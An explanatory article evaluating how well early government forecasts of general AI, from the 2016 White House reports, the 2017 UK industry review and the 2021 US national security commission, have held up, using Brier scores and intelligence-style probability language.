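# Early government forecasts of general AI and how they have held up

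## What the three reports were, and how to score a forecast that has not come due

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. In the mid-2010s, after advances in image recognition and similar tasks, governments began to write national AI policies, and some of the officials and advisers who drafted them said how far off they thought general AI was. In October 2016 the White House judged general AI very unlikely within 20 years. A British review of the AI industry followed in 2017, and a US national security commission finished its work in 2021.

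A timeline judgment is a statement about when a level of AI will arrive, or how likely it is to arrive by a given date. The White House's 20-year forecast runs until October 2036, so in December 2026 it is about halfway through its term. Judging it now requires being clear about what kind of claim it was and what could count against it.

### Who wrote the reports, and why

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) was written by an interagency subcommittee that had existed for five months. Its chairs were Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members came from seven White House offices and twenty departments and agencies, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.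 Between May and July 2016, the White House science office held five public workshops with universities and other partners and collected 161 responses to a request for comments. The report aimed to survey the state of AI and its uses, raise the policy questions that followed, and recommend actions to federal agencies. Only a small part of the text dealt with general AI.

The British review had a commercial purpose. Ministers announced it in March 2017 as part of the government's Digital Strategy and appointed Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, chief executive of the AI company BenevolentTech, to carry it out. According to the UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), they were to report on how the technology could best "thrive and grow" in the country. Seven months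 later, *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK* (Hall and Pesenti, 2017) made 18 recommendations on skills, data, research and the adoption of AI by businesses and public services. The review was independent, so its contents were advice to ministers, not government policy.

Congress created the third body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and asked it to recommend ways to advance AI to meet US security and defense needs. Members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Secretary of Defense two and the Secretary of Commerce one. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was the vice chair. VentureBeat noted that other members came from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Datanami (2021) reported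 that the commissioners unanimously approved the *Final Report* and submitted it on 1 March 2021. The commissioners' main worry was competition with China. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told the President and Congress that the country was unprepared for the AI era, and that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

Each group's remit affects how much a reader can fairly expect from it. The White House subcommittee's task was to watch for important milestones in AI. Congress required the commission to examine "the future evolution of AI," among other subjects. Hall and Pesenti were asked how to grow an industry over the next few years, which they could answer without any opinion on general AI.

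### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI is AI built for one kind of task. The National Science and Technology Council gave the examples of playing strategic games, translating languages, driving vehicles and recognising images. A narrow system can be far better than any person at its task and useless at everything else. For example, a program that beats the world champion at Go cannot label a photograph. The council explained that nobody had managed to extend a narrow system into a general one because engineers in 2016 mostly had to develop a separate method for each application. Five years later, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's final report, drew the same contrast, describing existing systems as having "narrow and deep competencies" fundamentally different from human abilities.

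The White House definition of general AI requires behaviour "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". Because the test is of behaviour, it does not matter whether the machine understands or feels anything. The word "cognitive" seems to exclude physical skills such as plumbing. The "full range" makes the bar very high, since a system that outdid every living mathematician but could not learn an unfamiliar office job would fall short. The definition does not specify whether "a person" is an average adult or a leading specialist in each field, and a system could meet the first standard years before the second.

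### An outcome, a date and a probability

A forecast can be scored only if it has a date, a probability (or words that convert into one), and an outcome defined well enough that people who otherwise disagree could agree on whether it had happened.

Forecasts of general AI most often fail in how they define the outcome, and they still do. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress set up a committee of senior defense officials to forecast AI development and plan for advanced systems such as AGI, but *Lawfare* pointed out that the text did not define AGI. *Lawfare* itself described AGI as a form of AI that could automate most job functions that now require human thinking. "Most job functions" is a lower bar than "the full range of cognitive tasks", so two officials using the two definitions could disagree about whether the same system meant the forecast event had occurred.

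The White House judgment does fairly well by comparison. It has a definition, though one with a weakness, and it covers a period of 20 years. Because it predicts that general AI will *not* arrive in that period, it could be proved wrong in any month before October 2036, but it can't be proved right until the period ends.

What it lacks is a number. "Very unlikely" is a phrase, and people read such phrases in wildly different ways.

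### From words to numbers

The classic example of this is in Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*. Kent served on the Board of National Estimates, which drafted the US government's main intelligence forecasts. In March 1951 the board warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the questioner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, all of whom had approved the sentence, what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

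Kent's remedy was a chart that tied a few fixed phrases to numbers. It drew a good deal of laughter and never became binding, but the idea survived. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, contains the current version. It requires US intelligence analysts who express a likelihood in words to choose from seven bands. "Almost no chance" means 1–5%, "very unlikely" 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, and so on up to "almost certain" at 95–99%.

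The directive was already in force when the White House subcommittee met, but it covers the analytic products of intelligence agencies, not public science policy reports. Three of the bodies with seats on the subcommittee did work under it, so its scale is a sensible guess at how an official reader would have understood the phrase. Kent's older chart implies a somewhat lower figure. Kent treated "highly likely" as a synonym for "almost certain", at about 93%, so the mirror-image phrase, "very unlikely", would be about 7%. A working figure of 10% fits both scales, and the 5–20% band gives a fair idea of the margin around it.

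### The Brier score

The standard tool for scoring a forecast stated as a probability is the Brier score. Glenn Brier, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), wanted a grade that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by misstating what they believed. Forecasters who knew how their superiors would grade them could "play the system" by issuing whatever forecast would earn the best grade.

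The score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Brier's original formula adds up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, and its values are twice the modern ones.) For a 10% forecast of general AI by October 2036, there are two possible results:

- If general AI does not arrive by then, the score is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01, which is close to perfect.
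- If it does arrive, the score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, which is close to the worst possible.

A forecaster who had shrugged and said 50% would get 0.25 either way.

We can estimate the forecast's score before 2036. If today's best estimate of the chance that general AI arrives by the due date were, for illustration, 70%, the expected score of the 10% forecast would be the average of its two possible scores, weighted by their chances: 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.57. The expected score of the 50% forecast would still be 0.25, which is much lower, and therefore better.

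The expected score of 0.57 comes from the formula (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where *f* is the old forecast and *q* is today's estimate. The first term, here 0.36, is the penalty for the forecast's distance from today's estimate. The second reflects the uncertainty that remains today, so even a forecaster who had said exactly 70% in 2016 would expect a score of 0.21. Forecasters also have a reason to be honest, because the first term is zero only when *f* equals *q*, and reporting anything other than their real belief worsens their own expected score.

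The table gives the expected score for both ends of the "very unlikely" band, for the working figure of 10%, and for the shrug.

| Today's estimate of arrival by October 2036 | Forecast of 5% | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 20% | Forecast of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
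| 90% | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

A 10% forecast and a 50% forecast have the same expected score if today's estimate of the chance of arrival by 2036 is 30%. For a 5% forecast, the scores are equal at an estimate of 27.5%, and for a 20% forecast, at 35%. The vagueness of "very unlikely" therefore matters less than it might seem. For any probability in that range, the White House forecast has a worse expected score than a 50% forecast once the chance of arrival by 2036 passes about a third, and a better one while that chance stays below about a quarter.

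### What a score cannot settle

An expected score depends on an estimate made in 2026, which could be wrong too. It also reflects evidence that the original forecasters did not have, so a forecast that now looks poor may still have been reasonable given the facts in 2016. Comparing it with what other informed people predicted at the time would help show whether it was.

A timeline judgment is "proved wrong" if general AI arrives during a period when its authors thought that very unlikely. Even this would not strictly refute a 10% forecast, because things with a 10% chance do happen, but the forecast would score very badly. A judgment "looks wrong" if it has not come due but present evidence gives it a poor expected score. A statement with no usable outcome, date or probability "cannot be scored", however sensible or foolish it sounds ten years later.

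A single event is also almost no evidence of calibration, which is how well a forecaster's probabilities match what happens over many forecasts. Events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 10% happen about one time in ten, and checking this takes a long series of forecasts. Brier used 85 rain forecasts to compare stated probabilities with how often it rained. A weather forecaster with no skill can also fall back on local climate records, but general AI has no such record. It arrives once or not at all, and if it arrives in 2031, that fact alone won't show whether the White House forecast was poorly calibrated or unlucky.

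Any judgments about general AI in the other two reports concern the same event as the first, so all three would succeed or fail together. The reports also drew on much the same group of people. The White House report adopted what its writers took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, Pesenti ran an AI company, and several of the US commissioners came from the largest technology firms. If that group was wrong in 2016, an official who relied on it in 2017 or 2021 was probably repeating the mistake, and three bad scores would count for little more than one.

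Because only stated forecasts can be scored, officials have an incentive not to make them. An official who commits to a date and a likelihood can receive a bad score such as 0.81, while one who writes nothing about general AI, or only that the future is uncertain, cannot. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence tries to counter this by telling its analysts not to avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", and to state the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect so that others can check it later. The 2016 White House report included a version of all three, although its writers were under no such instruction.

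## What the 2016 White House report said about when general AI would arrive

Three parts of the White House report give a view on when general AI would arrive: the covering letter, page 7 of the main text, and a footnote to that page. The wording differs in each, and different events would prove each view wrong.

### The letter, the main text and footnote 14

John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the letter, dated 12 October 2016. They thought it "very unlikely" that machines would have "broadly-applicable intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of humans" within the next 20 years. In the other half of the same sentence, they predicted that machines would overtake people at more and more individual tasks. They seem to have added the forecast mainly to keep readers from taking this progress as a sign that general AI was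 near.

On page 7 of the report, the National Science and Technology Council said the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" was that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". The council's Committee on Technology, which reviewed the report before publication, agreed. The council described general AI as a hypothetical future system whose behaviour would be at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive work, and saw a "broad chasm" between such a system and the narrow AI of 2016.

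The 20-year figure does not appear in that passage. Holdren and Smith may have arrived at it by reading "decades" as at least two, but they did not explain where it came from.

The letter also described a slightly different event from the one defined on page 7. "Comparable to" human intelligence is a looser standard than "at least as advanced as a person", and "broadly-applicable" is looser than "the full range". A system that handled most intellectual work about as well as people do, but failed at a few kinds of task, might meet the letter's description but not the page 7 definition. The letter's forecast is therefore the stronger claim, because it rules out, or nearly rules out, an event that is easier to achieve.

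Footnote 14 is attached to the consensus sentence. In it, the council wrote that expert opinion on the arrival date ranged "from 2030 to centuries from now", but named no source for the range. In the rest of the footnote, the council warned, with examples, that AI researchers had often been too optimistic.

### Scoring the three statements

The letter's forecast is the easiest to score: it comes due on 12 October 2036, and the working figure for "very unlikely" is 10%.

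The consensus sentence gives no likelihood and no firm date. Since "decades" means at least two, the sentence would be wrong if general AI arrived before October 2036. It would be more plainly wrong than the letter's forecast, because the council did not hedge. Taken literally, "will not be achieved" is a forecast of 0%, which would then get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Proving the sentence right is harder, because if general AI arrived in 2038, one reader could call 22 years "decades" and another could object that they had taken the word to mean thirty or forty.

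Footnote 14 describes what experts thought in 2016, so no later event can make it true or false. It cannot be scored as a forecast either, because its range extends centuries into the future and excludes very little. However, the range begins in 2030, so if general AI arrived before then, it would have come sooner than any expert in the council's range expected.

### Was there a consensus?

The early end of the range fits poorly with a literal reading of the report's forecast, because 2030 is six years before the earliest date that reading allows. But a consensus can exist despite a few outliers, and the footnote doesn't give the number of experts who expected general AI that early.

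On page 23, the council cited a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked AI researchers when they expected human-level AI. By the council's account, half of the respondents thought it at least 50% likely by 2040.

To see how badly this fits the letter, take a respondent in the middle of the group, who gave exactly 50% by 2040, and ask what that person should have said about 2036. It depends on how the probability is spread over the years:

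- If the chance of arrival is the same every year, it must be about 2.8% a year to reach 50% after 24 years. After 20 years it comes to 1 − 0.5^(20/24), or about 44%.
- If general AI has no chance of arriving in the first ten years, and the 50% is spread evenly over the next fourteen, then ten of those fourteen years fall before 2036. That gives 50% × 10/14, or about 36%.

To agree with a 10% forecast for 2036, the same respondent would have had to assign 10 percentage points to the first twenty years and 40 to the next four. The yearly chance would then jump twentyfold in 2036, and it is hard to think of a reason for that. Even a 20% forecast, the top of the "very unlikely" band, would leave 30 points for those four years.

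The council appears to use "private-sector" in this report to mean anyone outside the federal government. The "private-sector co-hosts" of its public workshops were universities and research associations, including the University of Washington, a state university. So a distinction between private companies and researchers in general probably doesn't explain why the council's account differs from Müller and Bostrom's survey.

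The government also contradicted the claim on the day it was published. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) was the companion document on research funding. NITRD, the federal computing research programme whose task force wrote the plan, dates its release to 12 October, the date on Holdren and Smith's letter. The task force wrote that "while there is no general consensus", most AI researchers believed general AI was still decades away. The two groups of writers were in close contact, since Felten and Garris's subcommittee had commissioned the plan in June and Garris also sat on the task force.

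The plan's wording is better, because a majority can expect a long wait even if a large minority doesn't and the median is 2040. Its passage on general AI gives no 20-year forecast and no probability. Its definition is also less demanding. It requires human flexibility and versatility in "a broad range of cognitive domains", but doesn't require the system to be at least as good as a person at everything.

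The 10% forecast could still have been reasonable. The council called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain", and a forecaster who thought AI researchers were habitually optimistic could fairly lower their 40% to 10%. But that would have been the council's own judgment, and it differed from the middle of the expert opinion the council cited. By calling the forecast a consensus, the council hid this disagreement from readers who stopped at page 7.

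The report also noted that the pace of improvement since about 2010 had "surprised AI experts", which should have made the council less confident about timing. On a standard image-recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, against about 5% for people. Labelling images is a narrow task, and the council warned against reasoning from such tasks to general intelligence. Still, it was relying on experts to judge when general AI would arrive, and they had just misjudged the speed of progress in their own field.

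The other is in a footnote on page 23, where the council cited a large review of technology forecasts. The review found that forecasts for more than ten years ahead "were rarely better than coin-flips". Holdren and Smith's forecast was for twenty years ahead.

### How the council reached its judgment

Ed Felten and Michael Garris chaired the subcommittee, which drew on workshops, private meetings and written comments. According to HPC User Forum slides on the initiative, its charter ran from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017, so the group was due to expire more than 19 years before anyone could conclusively judge the forecast.

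The workshops took place within about six weeks:

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts |

More than 2,000 people attended in person. At each stop the co-hosts also organised separate meetings or conference sessions, which government staff attended. No workshop was about forecasting, but general AI came up. Officials asked researchers what milestones would show that it was approaching. Leading researchers were optimistic that rapid progress would continue, but told officials there was "no clear path toward General AI".

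That last remark is the closest the report comes to giving an expert's reason for a long timeline, apart from the poor results of past attempts to generalize narrow AI. It is only moderately strong evidence. Not knowing how to build a technology is a good reason to doubt that it will arrive next year, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will arrive within twenty years, since someone may work out how in the meantime.

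The report does not explain how the council determined the experts' consensus. It recommends repeated surveys of expert opinion and describes prediction markets as a way to collect forecasts often, but it does not report using either method for its own forecast.

### What the public comments contained

The Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House's science staff, asked for the written comments in its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It published the request on 27 June and set a deadline of 22 July. It would not consider responses longer than 2,000 words, and it let people choose which questions to answer. The White House (2016) reported that the 161 responses came from individuals, academics, nonprofit organisations and industry.

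Dissent on timelines is hard to find in the responses to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The first 17 comments are mostly short, and several mention the *Terminator* films or lost jobs. A college student predicted that AI would grow until it was at least as complex as a human being, but none of the 17 gave a date for general AI.

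More substantial comments appear in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of highly capable AI. It reprinted excerpts from 14 responses about safety and the long term, and these don't contain a date either. Where they touch on timing, they mostly lean the same way as the council:

- Sven Koenig, for the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI, wrote that AI with superhuman, broad intelligence "is decades away and might never be realized".
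- Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that true general AI was unlikely "in the near-term".
- Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about the prospects of "superintelligent AI".

Koenig and Smith were discussing machines far more capable than humans, which the council's definition of general AI does not require. Their comments therefore support the 20-year forecast only indirectly, since someone could think superintelligence is remote and still expect human-level AI within 20 years.

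The closest thing to disagreement came from MIRI itself. Its executive director, Nate Soares, advised against broad regulation partly because of "high levels of uncertainty about the future of AI among experts". High uncertainty is hard to reconcile with a consensus, though it does not imply a short timeline. Manuel Beltran of Boeing called a research system at Reykjavik University the "first prototype AGI", but the excerpt does not forecast when a finished version might follow.

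The lack of dates is weak evidence that respondents agreed with the White House. The office had asked for comments on the workshop topics, so people had little reason to give a timeline. MIRI also chose its excerpts for their relevance to AI safety, so it could easily have left out a comment about dates.

### Reactions in 2016

MIRI did not object to the forecast, though its purpose was to prepare for the arrival of general AI. Its staff called the report "very promising", judged the recommendations on general AI "reasonable", and were pleased that the White House had discussed the subject at all. They singled out the council's support for research on "longer-term capabilities" and quoted the consensus passage in full without disputing it. Official attention probably mattered more to MIRI than the predicted date, because many people regarded the problem it worked on as science fiction.

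MIRI also pointed to an interview Obama had recently given to *Wired*. He described general AI as "a reasonably long way away" and spoke of it arriving, if at all, "over the course of three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are". Counted from 2016, that means 2046 to 2066. His figures were casual, but they were later than the 2040 median in his own administration's report.

The sharpest criticism came from Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to the council's remark that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought AI should be compared to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He argued that AI would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people, and that the public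 had a right to know how the most advanced systems worked and what they were for.

Hibbard suspected that the White House's "very smart people" knew they were understating the case and did so "to avoid alarming the public". His essay offers no evidence for this, and the report itself counts somewhat against it, because it openly describes the fear that superintelligent machines might leave humans "extinct at worst". Hibbard's complaint was also about the size of AI's effects, so it doesn't conflict with the view that general AI was very unlikely before 2036.

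### The December report and the missing "very"

The Executive Office of the President followed up two months later with *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, a report on jobs, wages and growth dated 20 December 2016. The report assumed that AI would stay narrow in the near term. It said that AI "still cannot replicate social or general intelligence, creativity, or human judgment", and it expected jobs that depended on those abilities to thrive. A separate box discussed the more radical possibility that AI would replace much of human work, but the report called that scenario speculative and did not date it.

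Holdren and Smith signed the covering letter again, this time with three of the president's economic and domestic policy advisers. They repeated October's 20-year forecast for general AI almost word for word, but changed "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

This moves the forecast up a whole band, to 20–45%, on the scale that US intelligence analysts use, so the working figure of 10% would become about 30%. The December version would then score much better if general AI arrived by the due date (0.49 instead of 0.81) and a little worse if it did not (0.09 instead of 0.01). It would have a better expected score than a 50% forecast if today's estimate of the chance of arrival by late 2036 were below 40%, while for the October version the estimate would have to be below 30%. "Unlikely" also matches the survey that the council had cited more closely, since the 36% and 44% worked out above both fall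 within the 20–45% band.

The change was probably not a considered revision. The five signatories did not mention it, and the economics report gives no sign of new evidence about general AI. They or their staff had made other small edits to the same paragraph, such as adding the word "continue", and may have cut "very" to tighten the sentence. If so, senior officials used interchangeably two phrases that intelligence analysts have to distinguish. The 10% figure for October is therefore an interpretation of their wording, and they may never have had a number in mind.

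## What the 2017 British review and the 2021 US commission said

Neither later report contains a forecast as clear as the one Holdren and Smith signed. Hall and Pesenti gave no date for general AI in the chapters where they explain what AI is. The US commissioners gave a rough date, "decades away", but in half a sentence of a draft. Both groups also made or borrowed more modest forecasts about growth, cars, medicine and the direction of research, which events have begun to test.

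### How Hall and Pesenti described AI

In their opening chapters, Hall and Pesenti treat AI as a set of techniques that let computers do complex tasks, and they don't separate narrow AI from general AI. They say the field had moved away from its early ambition of building "machines that think". They also leave ethics and the future of work out of their scope, which partly explains why they give no date for general AI, since its arrival date matters most for subjects like these. They had some reason for caution too, since they recount the Lighthill report, the pessimistic 1973 official review of British AI research.

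The remark about "machines that think" is the closest Hall and Pesenti come to a view on general AI. It describes what researchers were working on and is not a prediction, so it cannot be scored as a forecast. The description was doubtful even in 2017, because DeepMind, the best-known AI company in Britain, and OpenAI in the United States were both founded to build general AI. Most of the industry was doing more practical work, which is probably what they meant.

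Hall was a little less guarded outside the review. In an article for the University of Southampton a month later, Hall (2017) described systems that can "learn and begin to 'think' for themselves", but put "think" in quotation marks and qualified the claim straight after. Hall also expected automation to "escalate and accelerate". That has happened, but Hall gave no date or amount that could have shown the forecast to be wrong.

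### £630 billion by 2035

The review's most precise forecast came from the consultancy Accenture, which estimated that AI could add £630 billion to the UK economy by 2035 and raise annual growth from 2.5% to 3.9%.

The forecast's two figures, annual growth of 3.9% instead of 2.5% and a gain of £630 billion by 2035, are consistent only if growth rises gradually. Britain's economy was worth about £2 trillion a year in 2017. Growing at 2.5% a year, it would reach about £3.1 trillion in 2035. Growing at 3.9% from the first year, it would reach nearly £4 trillion, a gain of more than £850 billion. A gain of £630 billion implies an economy of about £3.75 trillion in 2035, which requires average growth of roughly 3.6% a year.

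Actual growth has been far lower, averaging about 1% a year between 2017 and 2025, according to official figures that include the pandemic slump and the recovery. The economy was therefore about 11% smaller in 2025 than it would have been on the 2.5% path, which was supposed to show growth without AI. To reach £3.75 trillion in 2035, at 2017 prices, the economy would have to grow by about 5.6% a year for ten years, which Britain has not achieved in any decade since the Second World War.

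This looks wrong as a forecast of the size of the British economy, but it is much harder to judge as a forecast of what AI will add. Accenture was estimating the difference between the economy with AI and without it, and only one of those can be observed. Brexit, the pandemic and the energy shock of 2022 all pushed growth down, so the 2.5% baseline would have been wrong even without AI. The growth figures alone don't rule out that AI has added a full percentage point a year and that growth would otherwise have been close to zero, though this is hard to believe because few British firms used AI for much before 2023.

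In Accenture's forecast, AI raises growth by 1.4 percentage points over the period to 2035, almost the same end year as in the White House forecast. That would be a very good result for an ordinary technology, but a surprisingly small one for machines that could do every kind of cognitive work as well as a person. Hall and Pesenti did not draw this conclusion, but the number they chose to lead with makes most sense if AI remains a useful tool until the mid-2030s. Oddly, Accenture's total is now most likely to come true if AI becomes far more capable than that.

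### Driverless fleets and robot doctors

Hall and Pesenti also used a forecast from another consultancy, PwC, which sorted uses of AI into those that were ready and those with medium-term or longer-term potential. In health care, PwC classed smarter scheduling as ready, data-driven diagnosis as medium-term and robot doctors as longer-term. For the car industry, fleets of self-driving cars for hire were a leading use. When the UK government (2017) announced the review, it took its two examples, "smarter scheduling of operations" and "on-demand self-driving cars", from this material.

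A forecast that gives an order but no dates is weak, but it can still be proved wrong if a later item arrives before an earlier one. In medicine, the order has held up fairly well. Hospitals could already buy scheduling software in 2017. AI that reads scans and helps with diagnosis came into regular use over the following years, and no health service has robots that diagnose and treat patients as a general practitioner and a surgeon would.

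The last category is a problem because "robot doctor" combines two jobs that have progressed at very different speeds. Anyone with a phone can now describe symptoms to a language model and get a reasoned list of possible causes. Examining a patient by hand, or operating without a surgeon in charge, is much further off. PwC was right to put the combined job last, but a reader in 2017 would probably not have guessed that machines would discuss symptoms so long before they could do the physical work.

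A 2017 press release presented hiring a self-driving car as a use of AI to look forward to. Fleets of such cars now exist, though they came slowly and mostly outside Britain. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. Chinese companies run similar fleets. In Britain, Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and ministers said in 2025 that they would allow small pilots from spring 2026 and bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

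PwC did not say when the fleets would come, so this does not prove it wrong. People both overestimated and underestimated AI's progress in this period. In 2017 several car and technology companies expected to master driving, a single task, within about five years, but it took longer. Writing fluent prose on any subject looked much harder, yet AI systems could do it sooner. A forecaster who had noticed only the delays to driverless cars would therefore have had good but misleading grounds for scepticism about general AI.

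The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wrote in its *Draft Final Report* (2021) that even after the science is settled, trying to put AI to use "is a slog", because organisations have to prepare data, adapt old equipment and change how people work. Such delays fit both the British growth figures and the slow spread of driverless cars. They also mean that slow economic effects are poor evidence about how capable AI has become.

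### "Decades away"

The commissioners gave their judgment on general AI at the end of a four-page survey of research, under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that more general AI would have an enormous impact if anyone achieved it. They argued that although breakthroughs "are decades away and in no way guaranteed", the country should still study and work towards systems with more human-like capabilities.

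The forecast is thus a concession within an argument for funding research. It has no footnote, although the draft has dozens. The nearest footnote, two sentences earlier, supports the statement that some groups were trying to build more general AI, and it cites two online lists of leading AGI companies, from *Towards Data Science* and *Analytics India Magazine*. The White House council had at least cited a survey of AI researchers. Some of the commission's staff were interested in the subject. Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) recall in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* that many of them had followed it since their early days on the staff.

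Scoring the sentence requires deciding what event it rules out, and there are at least three candidates.

The first is general AI in the White House sense. If "decades" again means at least two, the claim covers the period up to January 2041, more than four years beyond the end of the White House's. Taken literally, it is also a forecast of 0%, so its expected Brier score equals today's estimate of the chance that the event will happen. If that chance is 60%, the expected score is 0.60. A more lenient reading, at the 10% used for the White House, would lower it to 0.49. Under either reading, the later end date makes this a stronger claim than the White House's, because general AI is at least as likely to arrive by 2041 as by 2036.

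A second reading sets a much lower bar. The commissioners described AGI as the goal of "extending AI beyond narrow, vertical wedges of expertise", and most of the passage is about *more* general AI, which need not match people at everything. On this reading, the forecast was proved wrong within about two years. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write code, draft letters, translate and explain chemistry without a separate system for each.

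The third possibility depends on the word "breakthroughs". The commissioners mentioned a debate about whether general AI would come from specific breakthroughs or from steady gains along one or more dimensions of skill, but their forecast covers only breakthroughs. If general AI came gradually, a defender could say that they had never forecast when that would happen. This defence would rely on a technicality, and few readers in 2021 are likely to have read the sentence that way.

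The first reading is the fairest, because the next clause refers to "long-term goals" and human-like capabilities. On that reading, whether the judgment looks wrong or defensible depends on how likely general AI is by 2041, which nobody can settle yet.

### From the January draft to the March report

The phrase "decades away" is confirmed only in the January draft. In the web edition of the final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence shows the first sentence of the passage on general AI and hides the rest behind a button. That sentence is unchanged from the draft. Nearly everything around it, including the remarks on forecasting, the outlook for the next decade of research and the footnote on the limits of machine learning, also reappears with only small edits to style and numbering. The timeline may well have survived too, but the similarity of the surrounding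 text doesn't prove it.

Elsewhere the commissioners did change their account of AI's future. In January they compared AI to electricity, calling it "a very different kind of general purpose technology" but one at a similar point in its history. By March they thought the comparison too weak, and wrote in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* that AI "is not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity". They kept Thomas Edison's description of electricity as a "field of fields" and added his remark that everything discovered so far was very little compared with what might follow. They also acknowledged how much about AI "remains to be discovered".

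These edits made AI sound more significant and its future less certain. Both changes fit poorly with a confident statement that the most important advances are at least twenty years away. It is still consistent to believe that narrow AI will transform the world and that general AI is remote, and the commissioners seem to have held that position in January.

Some of their other warnings have dates but cannot be scored, because they describe only what "could" happen and so are compatible with every outcome. In the draft, they wrote that China "could" surpass the United States as the world's AI superpower within the next decade. According to VentureBeat, they also concluded in the final report that the United States "could lose military technical superiority" to China in the same period. American companies still have the strongest AI models in December 2026, and the decade has more than four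 years left.

### A warning the commissioners did not apply to themselves

The commissioners wrote that forecasting the future of AI "is difficult", in a passage that is certainly in the final report, two pages before "decades away". Their example was GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in 2020. GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network that is trained to predict text and can then do many tasks it was not separately built for. Five years earlier, the commissioners said, few people would have predicted systems whose writing was "almost indistinguishable from human prose".

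Five years before January 2021 was early 2016, a few months before the White House council began its work. The commissioners were in effect saying that the experts of that time had failed to foresee a major advance only four or five years away. Yet the draft's own forecast extends at least twenty years ahead and makes no allowance for another advance coming earlier than expected. Its one hedge, "in no way guaranteed", covers only the possibility that general AI might come very late or never.

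Suppose two forecasters in 2021 both think general AI will most likely arrive around 2050, and both describe their uncertainty with a bell curve centred on that year. The first is confident and uses a standard deviation of 5 years. This gives about a 4% chance of arrival before 2041, so "decades away" is a reasonable summary. The second thinks AI is hard to forecast and uses 15 years. After ruling out dates already past, that forecaster gets about a 25% chance of arrival before 2041, which is too high to leave out of an honest summary. If the commissioners believed that AI was hard to forecast, they should have sounded more like the second forecaster, even if they thought 2050 was a good guess.

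Elsewhere in the draft, the commission was even more confident. "The AI revolution is not a strategic surprise," it wrote, because the country could anticipate how research would turn into applications before facing the full consequences for national security. The commission used this to argue for acting early, but its argument depends on foresight, which was lacking with GPT-3.

NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* contains a better argument. In it, Schmidt and Work quoted Henry Kissinger's dilemma of statecraft: leaders have the most room to act when they know the least, and have often lost it by the time they know enough. Schmidt and Work applied this to competition with China, but it also supports preparing for general AI without waiting for a reliable date for its arrival.

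### What the commissioners expected from research

The same chapter contains forecasts that are easier to check. The commissioners wrote that the next decade of research would "likely" be defined by efforts to build existing knowledge into AI systems, find new ways of learning, and make systems more robust, general and trustworthy. Nearly six of those ten years have passed. US intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean a 55–80% chance, but "defined by" is too vague for that range to help much, so the specific expectations are more useful.

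| Expectation in the January 2021 draft | Position in December 2026 | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that summarise complex material and hold human-like conversations | Common consumer products since late 2022 | Right |
| Less dependence on data labelled by people | Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text | Right |
| Training on synthetic data | Developers use it widely | Right |
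| Complex models running on personal devices | Phones run small models, but the strongest need data centres | Partly right |
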